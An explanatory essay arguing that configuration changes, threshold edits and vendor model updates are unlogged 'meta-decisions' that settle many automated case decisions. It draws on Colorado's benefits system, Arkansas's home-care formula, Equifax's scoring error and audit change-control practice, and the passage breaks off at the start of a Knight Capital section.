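# Configuration changes and model updates as unlogged meta-decisions in automated organizations

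## What a meta-decision is and where its record is kept

Many organizations let software settle routine matters, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, approve a mortgage, hold a card payment or reopen a benefit file. Each of these is a case decision, a decision about one person, claim, transaction or request. The software makes it by applying thresholds, rules, models and instructions that somebody chose and can change. A meta-decision is a change to any of these inputs that determines the outcomes of many later case decisions. Engineers usually call it a configuration change, a release or a prompt edit rather than a decision, and they document it, if at all, separately from the cases it settles. Anyone who counts cases to find out how much people still decide, and how much vendors or AI systems do, will therefore miss it.

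### An invented example

A hypothetical insurer decides 10 million claims a year. A model gives every claim a fraud score between 0 and 1, and software refuses each claim that scores above 0.80. On 2 March an analyst lowers the threshold to 0.75. Over a year, 120,000 claims score above 0.75 but no higher than 0.80. The insurer would have paid these claims under the old threshold but now refuses them.

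The insurer keeps a decision log, a record of case decisions with one row per case, its outcome and who or what decided it. Four rows from that week look like this:

| Claim | Date | Fraud score | Outcome | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2041877 | 1 March | 0.77 | Paid | System |
| 2041902 | 1 March | 0.86 | Refused | System |
| 2093315 | 3 March | 0.77 | Refused | System |
| 2093316 | 3 March | 0.41 | Paid | System |

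It also keeps a change record, which is the ticket, version-control entry or release note that documents a change to a system. There the analyst's work takes up a single row:

| Change | Date | Setting | Before | After | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-318 | 2 March | Fraud refusal threshold | 0.80 | 0.75 | Claims analyst |

Claims 2041877 and 2093315 have the same score but opposite outcomes, and their rows in the log don't show why. From 2 March on, the log records about 330 such refusals a day, each with "System" in the last column. The change record names the analyst but lists no claim numbers.

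The 120,000 claims, 1.2% of the year's total, are flipped cases, meaning that their outcome differs between the old and new versions of the system. The insurer can count them from its log only because the log includes each claim's score. If the analyst had swapped the scoring model instead, each stored score would come from only one of the two models, and the insurer would need a replay, which means running the same past claims through both versions and comparing the results.

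### Where each kind of change leaves a trace

A threshold is a simple example of configuration. HMRC's *Configuration management*, engineering guidance from the UK tax authority, describes configuration as a way to change what software does without changing its code. HMRC's teams must keep all configuration in version control, which stores every earlier state of a file along with who changed it and when, and several people must review each change. Elsewhere, a threshold may be a number on an administrator's screen, and the only record of its changes is whatever log the product keeps.

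The people who change thresholds are often not programmers. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes a European payment firm where operations staff respond to a rise in false alarms by adjusting the risk-score threshold and the threshold for matching names to sanctions lists, but leave the legal rules unchanged. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) proposes a design that deliberately makes such changes easy by keeping thresholds outside the model, so staff can change them without retraining it. The design also stores the model identifier and the policy version with every decision, which keeps the link that the insurer's log lacks.

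Business rules ("refuse any claim filed more than a year after the loss") are usually kept in a rule engine, and their history in version control. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists what this open-source rule engine can record for each decision, including an identifier, the input, the result, the time, the client that sent the query and the revision of the rule bundle in force. There is no dedicated field for the rule's author, so an investigator has to find the revision in the version history and look for a name there. An organization can choose to put an owner's name in every row, because rule writers can attach labels that the log copies.

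A deployment log or a register of model versions is the natural place to record an organization's replacement of one model with another. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions for hiring systems in the EU, calls for entries that hold much more than the insurer's single row: the old and new versions, the time of activation, the reason, the affected components and the operator who initiated the change.

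A system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user's input, can be stored in a code repository, a database field or a vendor's web console, and only some of these keep old versions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats prompts, document retrieval, tools and guardrails as configuration over a fixed model. It recommends versioning them as one bundle and recording who authorized deployment, for what scope and on what conditions.

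A vendor's release can change case decisions at organizations that played no part in it. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, runs an automated underwriting system called Desktop Underwriter. Lenders use it for most of their loans, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). The system required a credit score of at least 620 until late 2025, when Fannie Mae's *Announcement SEL-2025-09 Selling Guide Updates* (2025) removed that minimum for new loan files created on or after 16 November. An applicant with a score of 610 could therefore get different answers in October and December from a lender that had changed nothing. Fannie Mae published the change about seven weeks ahead in its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025), but those notes are not part of any lender's decision log.

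This change may also make later ones harder to see. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* reported that a risk standard that Desktop Underwriter evaluates replaced the fixed minimum. That standard can be revised without the change appearing anywhere as one number replacing another.

### Three meanings of "unlogged"

People who call a change unlogged can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

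A change is unlogged in the literal sense when no record of it exists. This can happen even where logging is on. Splunk, a maker of log-analysis software, turns on its audit log of configuration changes by default, but its *Tracking configuration changes with audit logs* explains how administrators can skip operations on specific resources or keep only a sample of events. Records also expire. Firezone, which sells software that controls access to company networks, says in *Change Logs* that it records every committed change to an account's configuration, with the full state before and after, and keeps each entry for 90 days. If the invented insurer had such a log, a claimant who appealed in August would find no record of what happened on 2 March unless somebody had exported the entry. That matters because, as *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) argues, a reviewer has to examine a contested decision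 under the version in force when the system made it.

Probably more often, a record exists but is not linked to the cases, as with the insurer. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes typical compliance logs as recording only that a decision happened and which system made it, whereas a fuller record would add the model version and the thresholds. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, reviewed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that combined model output, rule evaluation, infrastructure and governance information in one record. The two sources are not independent, since the first builds on the schema Solozobov proposes to fill this gap. His survey also excluded formats without a published field-by-field specification, so it provides little evidence about what companies have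 built for themselves.

When the link is missing, an investigator can try to rebuild it from dates. If refusals at 0.77 begin on 2 March and the threshold changed the same day, the inference is easy. It is harder if four teams changed four settings that afternoon.

A Canadian case shows a partial link in a working system. Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for their automated decision systems. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts about 300,000 recalculations of unemployment benefits each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the program can close files where nothing would change. The department answered yes to keeping an up-to-date log of changes and to identifying the system version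 behind each decision. It answered no on whether the audit trail shows an authorized decision-maker, and no on whether the trail includes change control, the procedure by which an organization requests, reviews, tests, approves and records changes. An auditor could therefore trace a claimant's file to a system version, and perhaps from there to an entry in the change log, but the audit trail would not show who approved the change. These are the department's own answers about a system it rated at the lowest impact level. Employment and Social Development Canada's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* lists the system among those in current use.

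The remaining meaning is the hardest to detect because the record looks complete, but the entry names someone other than the change's real author. *Admin activity logs*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a log that records the email address, IP address and type of the user who performed each action. Suppose the insurer's analyst took the figure of 0.75 from a consultant's slide, or from an AI assistant's recommendation, and typed it in. Such a log would hold the analyst's address, which correctly identifies the account that made the change but not the source of the idea. Automatic changes can also obscure who was responsible. Firezone leaves the name field empty for changes its own software makes, such as copying group memberships from a customer's staff directory, and hides those entries from the default view. An administrator may well have caused such a change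 by editing the directory by hand.

### Author, approver, executor, vendor

Most of this confusion comes from recording a single name for several roles. The author devised the change, the approver authorized it, and the executor, a person or a program, put it into operation. In a small firm, one employee may fill all three roles. In the insurer's case, the consultant could be the author, the head of claims the approver, and the analyst the executor, but the change record has room only for the analyst's name.

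Canada's questionnaire partly separates the roles. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out revised wording under which departments must state who developed a system and, separately, who configured it. For each question, they choose among their own institution, another federal institution, another government and a non-government third party. But the answers describe the system as a whole, not each later change to it.

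A vendor is an outside supplier whose software, model or scores an organization relies on. It can author, approve and execute a change without involving the customer. On 17 March 2022, a code change to the Online Model Server at Equifax, one of the large US credit bureaus, introduced an error into credit scores, which Equifax resolved by 8 April, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, a case summary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, attributes the error to "test code" in a live scoring server. Lenders received the wrong scores and had no reason to doubt them. A lender's decision log from those weeks could accurately record the score received, the cut-off applied and the refusal without showing why the applicant failed.

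Nobody has published a count of the flipped cases. Equifax estimated that the error lowered the scores of about 76,000 New Yorkers. CPA Practice Advisor's *CFPB Orders Equifax to Pay $15 Million Fine for Improper Investigations* reports the regulator's figure of several hundred thousand consumers with miscalculated scores. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026) says the error may have affected about 4 million people. A wrong score flips a case only if it moves the applicant across a lender's cut-off, so finding those cases would require joining Equifax's corrected scores to the lenders' own logs.

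### Why counting case decisions misleads

An analyst settled 120,000 of the insurer's 10 million decisions in one afternoon, and whoever first chose 0.80 settled many more. The log records all 10 million as the system's decisions, so it leaves out the people who set the rule.

The log can be wrong in the other direction just as easily. Suppose the insurer, worried about appearances, hires clerks to sign every refusal, and the threshold now comes from a vendor or an AI system. The clerks check that the score exceeds the threshold and sign. The log now credits people with every refusal, including the 120,000, although the clerks chose nothing. Dividing the credit between those who set a rule and those who apply it requires some arithmetic, and there is more than one defensible method.

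Real arrangements are rarely this clear, since a clerk who can refuse to sign is doing more than applying a rule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* avoids drawing the line by covering any system that makes an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". A log of overrides helps here, and the Canadian benefits system has a process for keeping one. But a low override rate is ambiguous, because the clerks may be looking hard at each case and agreeing with a good rule, or they may have stopped looking.

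When a claim scores 0.77 against the insurer's threshold of 0.75, the software refuses it, and no claims handler can depart from the rule. A person could last have chosen otherwise on 2 March. One objection to the idea of a meta-decision is that no decision is made until someone applies the setting. Nobody is refused until a claim arrives, and the refusal is what the claimant receives and can appeal. This objection has force where the person applying a rule may depart from it. A memo telling claims handlers to be wary of scores above 0.75, for example, would leave the decision to them.

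Accountability researchers have mostly taken a broad view of what should be open to examination. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes tracing the decisions and actions people take both when they design a system and while it runs. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) treats everything leading up to a particular decision as something a reviewer may need to see. These are choices of definition, so they don't show that a narrower definition is wrong.

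The objection is right that a setting matters only through the cases it reaches. If the analyst had lowered the threshold on a test copy, or moved it across a range where no claim ever scores, no outcome would have changed and there would be no meta-decision to record. The Canadian directive likewise excludes systems in test environments. Equifax's error began when test code entered production, and apparently nobody there meant to lower anyone's score. The change was still a meta-decision because of its effects, though it had an executor and no author in any useful sense. Even if we call it an accident and reserve the word "decision" for deliberate choices, an investigator would need the same records to find the applicants it harmed.

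## How software changes came to be seen as rule-making, 2002 to 2026

Scholars of public administration were asking who decides in an automated office well before machine learning reached most government agencies. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis studied Dutch agencies that paid student grants and collected traffic fines. Front-line officials in such agencies had once read each file and used some judgment. Bovens and Zouridis argued that as software took over the files, this discretion moved to the people who designed the systems, because turning a statute into code means settling questions that the statute leaves open. A designer's harsh reading of the statute affected everyone whose case the system handled, not just the people who came to one official's desk.

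In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the US legal scholar Danielle Citron turned much the same observation into a legal complaint. An American agency that decides about one person generally owes that person notice and a chance to be heard. If it makes a rule for many people, it usually has to consult the public first. Citron argued that automated systems both decide individual cases and make rules, but meet neither requirement. Programmers alter policy when they translate it into code, and nobody consults the public about the code.

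Citron used food stamps, the government's help with buying groceries, to show how programming can create new rules. Federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still more. A programmer who prefers yes-or-no questions and knows little about welfare law may be tempted to code only the three-month limit. People covered by an exception would then lose their food stamps under a rule that no legislature or agency had adopted. Citron did not put all the blame on programmers, because officials sometimes develop informal office policies that software can also turn into fixed rules.

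### Colorado's wrong rules

Most of Citron's evidence on wrong rules came from the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004. It handles food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Between the launch and April 2007, she found, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. Some examples, with the date of the release notes that recorded each correction:

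| Benefit | What the wrong rule did | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Refused pregnant women for not being in an "approved facility" | February 2005 |
| Food stamps | Refused to count phone bills as a household expense | April 2005 |
| Food stamps | Accepted college students who worked too few hours to qualify | July 2005 |
| Medicaid | Excluded a child's relatives because the child had Medicaid | December 2006 |
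| Food stamps | Cut off people with past drug problems | February 2007 |
| Medicaid | Applied unauthorized income and asset limits to patients with breast or cervical cancer | March 2007 |

The last of these was no secret. The *Denver Post* had written about it in May 2005, nearly two years before the correction.

Citron could give these details only because a change record existed. She had filed a public-records request for the system's decision tables, where the state's programmers encoded policy, and the accompanying notes, but she received only the list of fixes. Her figure is therefore best read as a count of errors that somebody noticed and repaired. The list did not show who had devised the original rules. The system asked food-stamp applicants whether they were beggars, for example, and Citron could not establish whether a programmer or a policy official had come up with the question.

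It is also unclear how many people the 900 rules affected. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong eligibility decisions and benefit calculations, and the error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. But a wrong decision can come from a wrong rule or from a wrong fact about the applicant, and the system kept no audit trail that would show which. Staff made the records less accurate by entering fictitious data to get around rules they knew were faulty.

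State programmers wrote and maintained the decision tables in those years, while a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them and ran the system. The consulting firm Deloitte, which had counted 175 defects in the Medicaid rules in 2005, took over the programming and updates in 2018. According to *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System*, a briefing from the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an antipoverty group, the state pays $30 million to $50 million a year, including a minimum number of "pool hours" that it must buy whether or not it needs them. The briefing also reports that Deloitte still receives full payment after missing a service target if it can point to a defect that existed before it took over, and that Deloitte itself was responsible for identifying those defects in 2018.

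The group wants a new contractor and a new system, so it has reason to choose unflattering facts. Still, the backlog it cites comes from the state health department, which reported 57 projects waiting in 2024. Deloitte estimated the work would take 175,500 to 250,000 hours over two years. In one case, a county worker found a fault that kept a woman off coverage during a high-risk pregnancy, and the repair took at least two months. When the backlog is that long, whoever sets the order of repairs also decides which wrong rules stay in effect and cause more people to be refused.

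### What an agency must do before it makes a rule

Citron said that programmers bypass notice-and-comment rulemaking. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, an agency adopting a binding rule publishes a proposal, invites public comment, and then issues a final rule that responds to the comments and explains its basis. Brown, Richardson and colleagues, in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, a study of lawsuits by people with disabilities, note that the public usually gets at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. States have their own versions of the act, which govern how they run programs such as Medicaid. The federal act exempts several kinds of rule, including those about an agency's internal organization and procedure and "interpretative" rules, which clarify an existing norm without creating a new one.

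The act defines a rule as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Nobody at the Colorado agency meant to state anything about cancer patients, but Citron argued that a coding mistake could still count as a rule because courts look at an agency's conduct as well as its intentions. In a case she relied on, a federal appeals court treated a supposedly non-binding policy statement as a new rule after the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases, whereas software would have followed it in all of them.

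That agency had written down its policy and chosen to follow it, so the case is quite different from a programming error. Citron's argument applies better to a deliberate edit, such as a lower threshold or a new formula.

### The Arkansas home-care formula

A deliberate change of this sort reached the courts in Arkansas. The state's Medicaid program pays for attendants who help disabled people dress, wash and eat at home. Nurses used to assess each person and set the weekly hours, until the Department of Human Services replaced their discretion with an algorithm. Brown and colleagues recount that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of paid care a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, mention an amputee whose care the system reduced because he had "no foot problems".

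Ledgerwood and six others sued. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by 43% on average, but their lawsuit challenged how the state had introduced it. The department had gone through a rulemaking in 2015, but its proposal, according to Brown and colleagues, did not mention that the method for setting hours would change.

The courts decided less than some later accounts suggest. In 2017 the state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected only the named plaintiffs. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the court agreed that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm, were likely to win, and did not have to exhaust the department's own appeals first. The final judgment came on 14 May 2018, when Judge Wendell Griffen of the Pulaski County circuit court barred the department from using the method for anyone until it had properly adopted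 a rule allowing it.

The department obtained an emergency rule the same week. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that state law permits such rules without public notice where there is "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or where federal law requires them. Griffen suspended this one as "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and held the department in contempt. The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in April 2019. A dissenting opinion quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette said the department seemed to have got around the judge by "running to the legislature".

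By the time the appeal was decided, the department had used the ordinary procedure to adopt a new rule, effective 1 October 2018, and Griffen's court had lifted the ban. The Arkansas Supreme Court therefore dismissed the department's appeal as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The justices expressly declined to say how closely an agency must follow the notice requirements to be in "substantial compliance" with them.

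The litigation produced one trial judge's final order, since dissolved, and a Supreme Court ruling on what the plaintiffs would probably prove. Both concerned a published rule whose notice left out the most important change, that a formula would replace nurses' judgment. Neither court had to consider whether a later adjustment to the formula would need its own notice.

The state court banned the use of the method, although Calo and Citron credit a federal court with stopping the Arkansas system. In a separate federal case about the letters that told people about their cuts, the judge required each letter to explain the specific factors behind that person's reduction, but not the algorithm's full design. Such a letter helps someone contest a case decision, but it would not have given the public a say in the meta-decision, the change of method that cut hours across the program.

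Public comment had some effect once the state allowed it. Critics of the proposed replacement rule persuaded the department to adopt a more clearly described algorithm, but the legislature later made the department abandon that one too. Brown and colleagues describe the next system as less reliant on algorithms but still problematic. They also warn that an agency can reinstate a program by fixing the procedure without changing the substance.

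### Buying software and buying policy

During the Arkansas litigation, agency officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and its designers and vendors were unable or unwilling to explain it. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) trace this kind of ignorance to the way governments buy technology. Purchasing law aims at a fair price and fair competition between bidders. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result, and contracting is largely exempt from the procedures for making policy. But the products involve policy choices, such as how many false alarms are acceptable for each true one, or how confident a model must be before it flags a person. An agency that merely buys the product leaves these choices to the vendor.

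Mulligan and Bamberger open with COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending and that Wisconsin judges consulted in sentencing. A defendant challenged its use up to the state's highest court, but the courts could never determine how the software took account of gender. Mulligan and Bamberger also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it. Most agencies had no access to the model's design or to the process for adjusting it.

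Software keeps changing after a government signs the contract for it. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that systems that learn while in use make policy repeatedly, "over time as they adapt and change". These changes may not require a new purchase, so they can escape even the limited scrutiny that purchasing law provides. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat adopting these systems as policymaking from the start, put expert reasons on the record, and use designs that show officials the settings that embody value judgments and keep officials involved as the system evolves.

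The argument is harder to apply to a vendor that only carries out instructions. If Colorado's officials specify a new income limit and Deloitte codes it correctly, the state is the author and approver of the change and Deloitte is its executor. The vendor makes policy when it has to decide something the instructions don't cover, and a contract for thousands of programming hours doesn't show how often that happens.

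### The Social Security tool and Talbert's test

In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026), Eli Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, extends the rulemaking argument to software that leaves the final decision with a person. His main example is eCAT, the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, which examiners must use when they first assess a claim for Social Security disability benefits. The tool leads them through a five-step evaluation, screen by screen, and produces a standard document explaining the decision. If the claimant appeals, administrative judges and then federal courts review that document.

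A regulation sets the five steps, and eCAT doesn't alter them, but it controls the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they see at each step. In Administrative Message 14056, issued with version 9.0, the agency reported that it had modified eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a determination. (The medical-vocational rules use a claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining capacity for work to determine whether the claimant is disabled.) The agency changed the software's configuration but not the regulation, and in Talbert's view this adjusted how the legal standard worked across all cases. A later case file would lack one line of reasoning, and nothing in it would show a court that the software had ruled that reasoning out.

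The agency has a fair defense, based on the word "inadvertently." If examiners had been using Rule 204.00 by mistake, blocking it enforced existing policy, much as Colorado's corrections did. Talbert does not say how many determinations came out differently afterwards. He concedes that his other example, an edit that removed one of the immigration detention tool's possible recommendations, is analytically stronger.

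He does not want every software change to go through rulemaking, and he proposes a test with three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Officials must use the system, and its decisions affect benefits, liberty or another legally protected interest.
2. The system's structure limits, across cases, the lines of reasoning that the law would permit.
3. That structure shapes the official record on which courts rely.

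An agency whose system meets the test should disclose the main features that steer decisions and assess material changes under the existing notice-and-comment requirements. Talbert excludes minor interface changes, threshold adjustments and workflow refinements, as long as they don't alter the available reasoning or "materially affect outcome distributions".

That proviso matters a lot for thresholds. Suppose a public benefits agency made the same edit as the invented insurer, with the same 120,000 flipped cases. Those cases would be 1.2% of the year's total, but if the agency had been refusing 300,000 claims a year, refusals would rise by 40%. Talbert does not say which of these measures decides whether an effect is material.

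There is also a gap between the proviso and the test itself. An edit that changes the outcome of 120,000 cases is, on a natural reading, too consequential for the exclusion. But it may not meet the second condition either, because it removes no line of reasoning and the software still compares a score with a number. The test was built around eCAT, where a person reasons through a series of screens. It doesn't quite fit a system in which nobody reasons about the individual case, even though that system is more binding because no examiner can depart from it.

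Older law offers some support for treating the choice of a number as rule-making. Citron cites *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a requirement that certain fences be eight feet high. The department had issued the requirement as an interpretation of an existing rule, but nothing in that rule implied eight feet rather than some other height, so the department should have consulted the public. A fraud threshold of 0.75 looks similar, since no statute implies it. The analogy is imperfect because fence owners had to comply with the eight-foot rule, whereas a fraud threshold doesn't require claimants to do anything. Even so, Talbert's exclusion seems sound only when an agency has measured a threshold change and found that it changes few outcomes, because a change called a "threshold adjustment" isn't necessarily minor.

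### The case against rulemaking for every change

Agencies have a serious objection to treating every software correction as a rulemaking, starting with the number of corrections. If Colorado made its 900 or so corrections over the 31 months that Citron studied, it corrected about 29 rules a month. Providing a proposal, a comment period and a reasoned response for each would have meant starting a rulemaking almost every day. Arkansas needed 140 days from Griffen's order to the start of its new rule. Waiting that long before each correction, to allow for public participation, would have kept pregnant women and cancer patients off Medicaid.

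Failing to update a system can also do harm. Idaho set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities using a formula that it knew it should recalibrate every year to reflect current costs. It didn't, and Brown and colleagues list this among the failings for which a federal court found the tool unconstitutional. Requiring a public consultation before each recalibration would give an agency one more reason to put it off.

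The law already allows much of this. Changes to an agency's internal procedure are exempt, and most edits to a case-handling system are presumably procedural, such as changes to the order of screens or the routing of files. Agencies may also develop policy case by case instead of by rule. Talbert answers that a setting fixed in advance, which no examiner can adjust, is the opposite of case-by-case judgment, and that labelling a tool procedural doesn't make it so. Both answers are persuasive for settings that determine outcomes, but they have little bearing on most changes, which are routine.

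Citron accepted much of the reply in 2008. She saw no need for new rulemaking when an agency corrects a programming mistake, because the correction restores a rule that has already been through the required procedure. She also accepted that agencies could not write a rule for every interpretation that coding involves. She reserved rulemaking for interpretations that the existing rule cannot support, such as the question about beggars. For the rest, she proposed less burdensome safeguards: agencies would publish their source code, keep audit trails of the rules applied in each case, and run test cases written by independent policy experts before launch and whenever policy changed.

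A test case about a cancer patient with modest savings would probably have caught Colorado's most notorious rule before anyone was refused, but it would not have shown how many people the rule would affect. To find that out, an agency needs to run the rule on real past cases. Product and financial regulators also have to sort changes that need scrutiny from those that don't. Neither a change's legal label nor the number of decisions it reverses is enough by itself to do this. Correcting the cancer rule may well have reversed many decisions, but it needed no public comment because it restored the published policy. Lowering a refusal threshold might reverse just as many under a policy the public has never seen.

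## How auditors came to rely on change control, 2002 to 2019

In 2002, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act made executives and outside auditors answer for the checks behind a company's accounts. Software already carried out many of those checks, so auditors needed to know who could change the software and how. They turned to change control, which IT departments had developed mainly to keep their systems running. Unlike rulemaking, change control gives the public no say in a change, but it produces most of the records that somebody investigating a meta-decision can hope to find.

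### One change from request to record

Suppose the invented insurer had put its new fraud threshold through a full procedure:

1. The analyst files a request to lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75.
2. A colleague assesses the impact, which usually means listing the systems that read the setting and the ways the change could disrupt them.
3. A tester enters the new value in a copy of the system and checks that the software refuses a claim scoring 0.77 and pays one scoring 0.74.
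4. The analyst writes a back-out plan, which in this case is to set the threshold back to 0.80.
5. The head of claims, who did not write the change, approves it.
6. An administrator enters the new value in the live system at an agreed time and watches for trouble.
7. The insurer keeps the ticket, with the names, the dates and the test results.

The fifth step satisfies a common regulatory requirement called segregation of duties. Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) group, which studies how organizations build and run software, explains in *Streamlining change approval* that each change must be approved by someone other than the person who wrote it, so that no individual controls the process from end to end. The approver may be a colleague who reads the edit, a senior manager, or a change advisory board, which is a committee that reviews proposed changes.

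The test in the third step shows that the software uses the new number, but like the test cases Citron proposed, it does not measure how many people the change will affect. HMRC warns its engineers that configuration is typically harder to test well than code.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Few changes go through all seven steps. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for managing IT services that began as UK government guidance in the 1980s, sorts changes into three categories. Staff assess and approve each normal change individually. They do the same for an emergency change, such as an urgent security fix, but faster, and may complete some of the paperwork afterwards. A standard change is a familiar, low-risk type of change that somebody has approved in advance, so staff don't need approval each time they make it.

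Large organizations could hardly manage without approving some types of change in advance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined more than one million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. King reports an average of 35,000 per firm in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. At that rate, a board that met weekly to consider every change would have had about 670 on each agenda. Advance approval works much like setting a threshold, since one decision settles many later ones that nobody considers separately.

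The categories are a reasonable guide to the risk of an outage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. But a technically trivial change can still alter the outcome of many cases. If the insurer adjusts its fraud threshold every month, it could sensibly class the adjustment as standard, because the steps are familiar and easy to reverse. Then no one would have approved the specific value of 0.75. Replacing a database server might well go to the board, even though it should not change the outcome of any case.

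### Testing a control once

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's management to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors of larger companies must give their own opinion. A control is a check meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts, such as refusing to pay an invoice that matches no order. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors. The PCAOB issued its first major standard after what it called "spectacular audit failures" and replaced it in 2007 with the one now in use.

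When a clerk checks invoices, an auditor has to examine a sample from different times of year, because the clerk may be more careful in some months than in others. Software should treat the same invoice the same way all year. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) therefore lets auditors generally treat an automated control as less risky, provided that the company has effective general IT controls, which govern program changes, program access and computer operations.

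The standard also allows what it calls benchmarking, in which an auditor tests an automated control in one year and uses the result as a baseline. In later years the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the test, provided that the general IT controls are effective and continue to be tested, and that the auditor verifies the automated control has not changed since the baseline. The evidence for this can include a report of when the company last compiled each program (translated it into a form that computers can run). The baseline eventually needs renewing, but the PCAOB sets no fixed interval.

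Benchmarking only makes sense if one version of the software handles every transaction until somebody changes it. Financial auditors have accepted that premise for almost two decades, and the idea of a meta-decision depends on it too. An auditor who relies on benchmarking doesn't need to retest the invoice check on this year's payments, but does need to know about every change to the check.

An auditor can't tell from a program's compilation date alone whether an automated control still works the same way. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. An employee could alter a rate, and so change every later calculation, without changing the program or its compilation date. The PCAOB therefore warns in its standard that an automated control may depend on related files, tables and parameters.

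The PCAOB also considers benchmarking especially suitable for purchased software when the vendor does not let customers modify the source code. This is sound for software on a company's own computers, which stays the same until the company installs an update, but less reassuring for a service like Desktop Underwriter, which Fannie Mae can change for every lender at once. The standard has a separate procedure for outside services, which lets the company's auditor rely on another auditor's report on the vendor's controls. If that report is too old, the company's auditor asks management whether it has noticed any changes at the vendor since. Management can miss such changes, as the lenders that received wrong scores from Equifax in March 2022 presumably did.

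Auditors also ask a narrower question than a refused claimant would. Under the PCAOB's definition, internal control should give reasonable assurance that a company spends money only as its management has authorized. The new threshold of 0.75 meets that standard if the head of claims approved it. An auditor would consider whether it refuses honest people only if those refusals could seriously distort the accounts, for instance because the insurer owes money on claims it should have paid.

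### A settings log that starts switched off

A log of changes to a setting helps an auditor verify that it has not changed. Many large businesses do their accounting and invoicing with software from SAP, a German company. The software keeps such settings in database tables, and for years it did not record changes to those tables unless the customer turned logging on. SAP's *REC/CLIENT Parameter in the System Profile* gives the default as "OFF (no changes are logged)". SAP describes this as normal only during installation and testing, and tells customers to log the tables relevant to invoicing once the system is live.

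To turn on the table log, an administrator has to activate logging for the system and for each table. A separate setting covers changes that staff prepare in one system and then transport to another, as careful organizations do so that they can test changes first. Without that setting, the table log may omit these changes, although the transport system keeps its own records.

SAP's advice on how widely to log has also been inconsistent. A single SAP installation can contain several "clients", self-contained units with their own data. The parameter's documentation warns that logging in all of them can seriously slow the system and recommends limiting it to one, but SAP's *Logging Changes to Table Data* recommends logging in all clients of a live system.

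SAP (2021) later began logging changes to tables that matter to the business by default. The new defaults arrived with the 2021 release of S/4HANA, its main product, and apply to new installations, system copies and conversions from older products. They also cover transports. Customers can opt out, but SAP advises against it. SAP did not list routine upgrades among these cases, so whether a company has a log may still depend on the age of its installation.

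Without a log, an auditor who compares this year's setting with last year's can miss a change that was made and reversed in between. Suppose that on 2 March an employee raises the amount by which an invoice may exceed its purchase order, then restores the old limit on 30 November. The two year-end values match, so the comparison doesn't show that the company paid invoices under a different rule for nine months. Turning on the log in December won't record those earlier changes.

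### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because a technician missed one of eight servers. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

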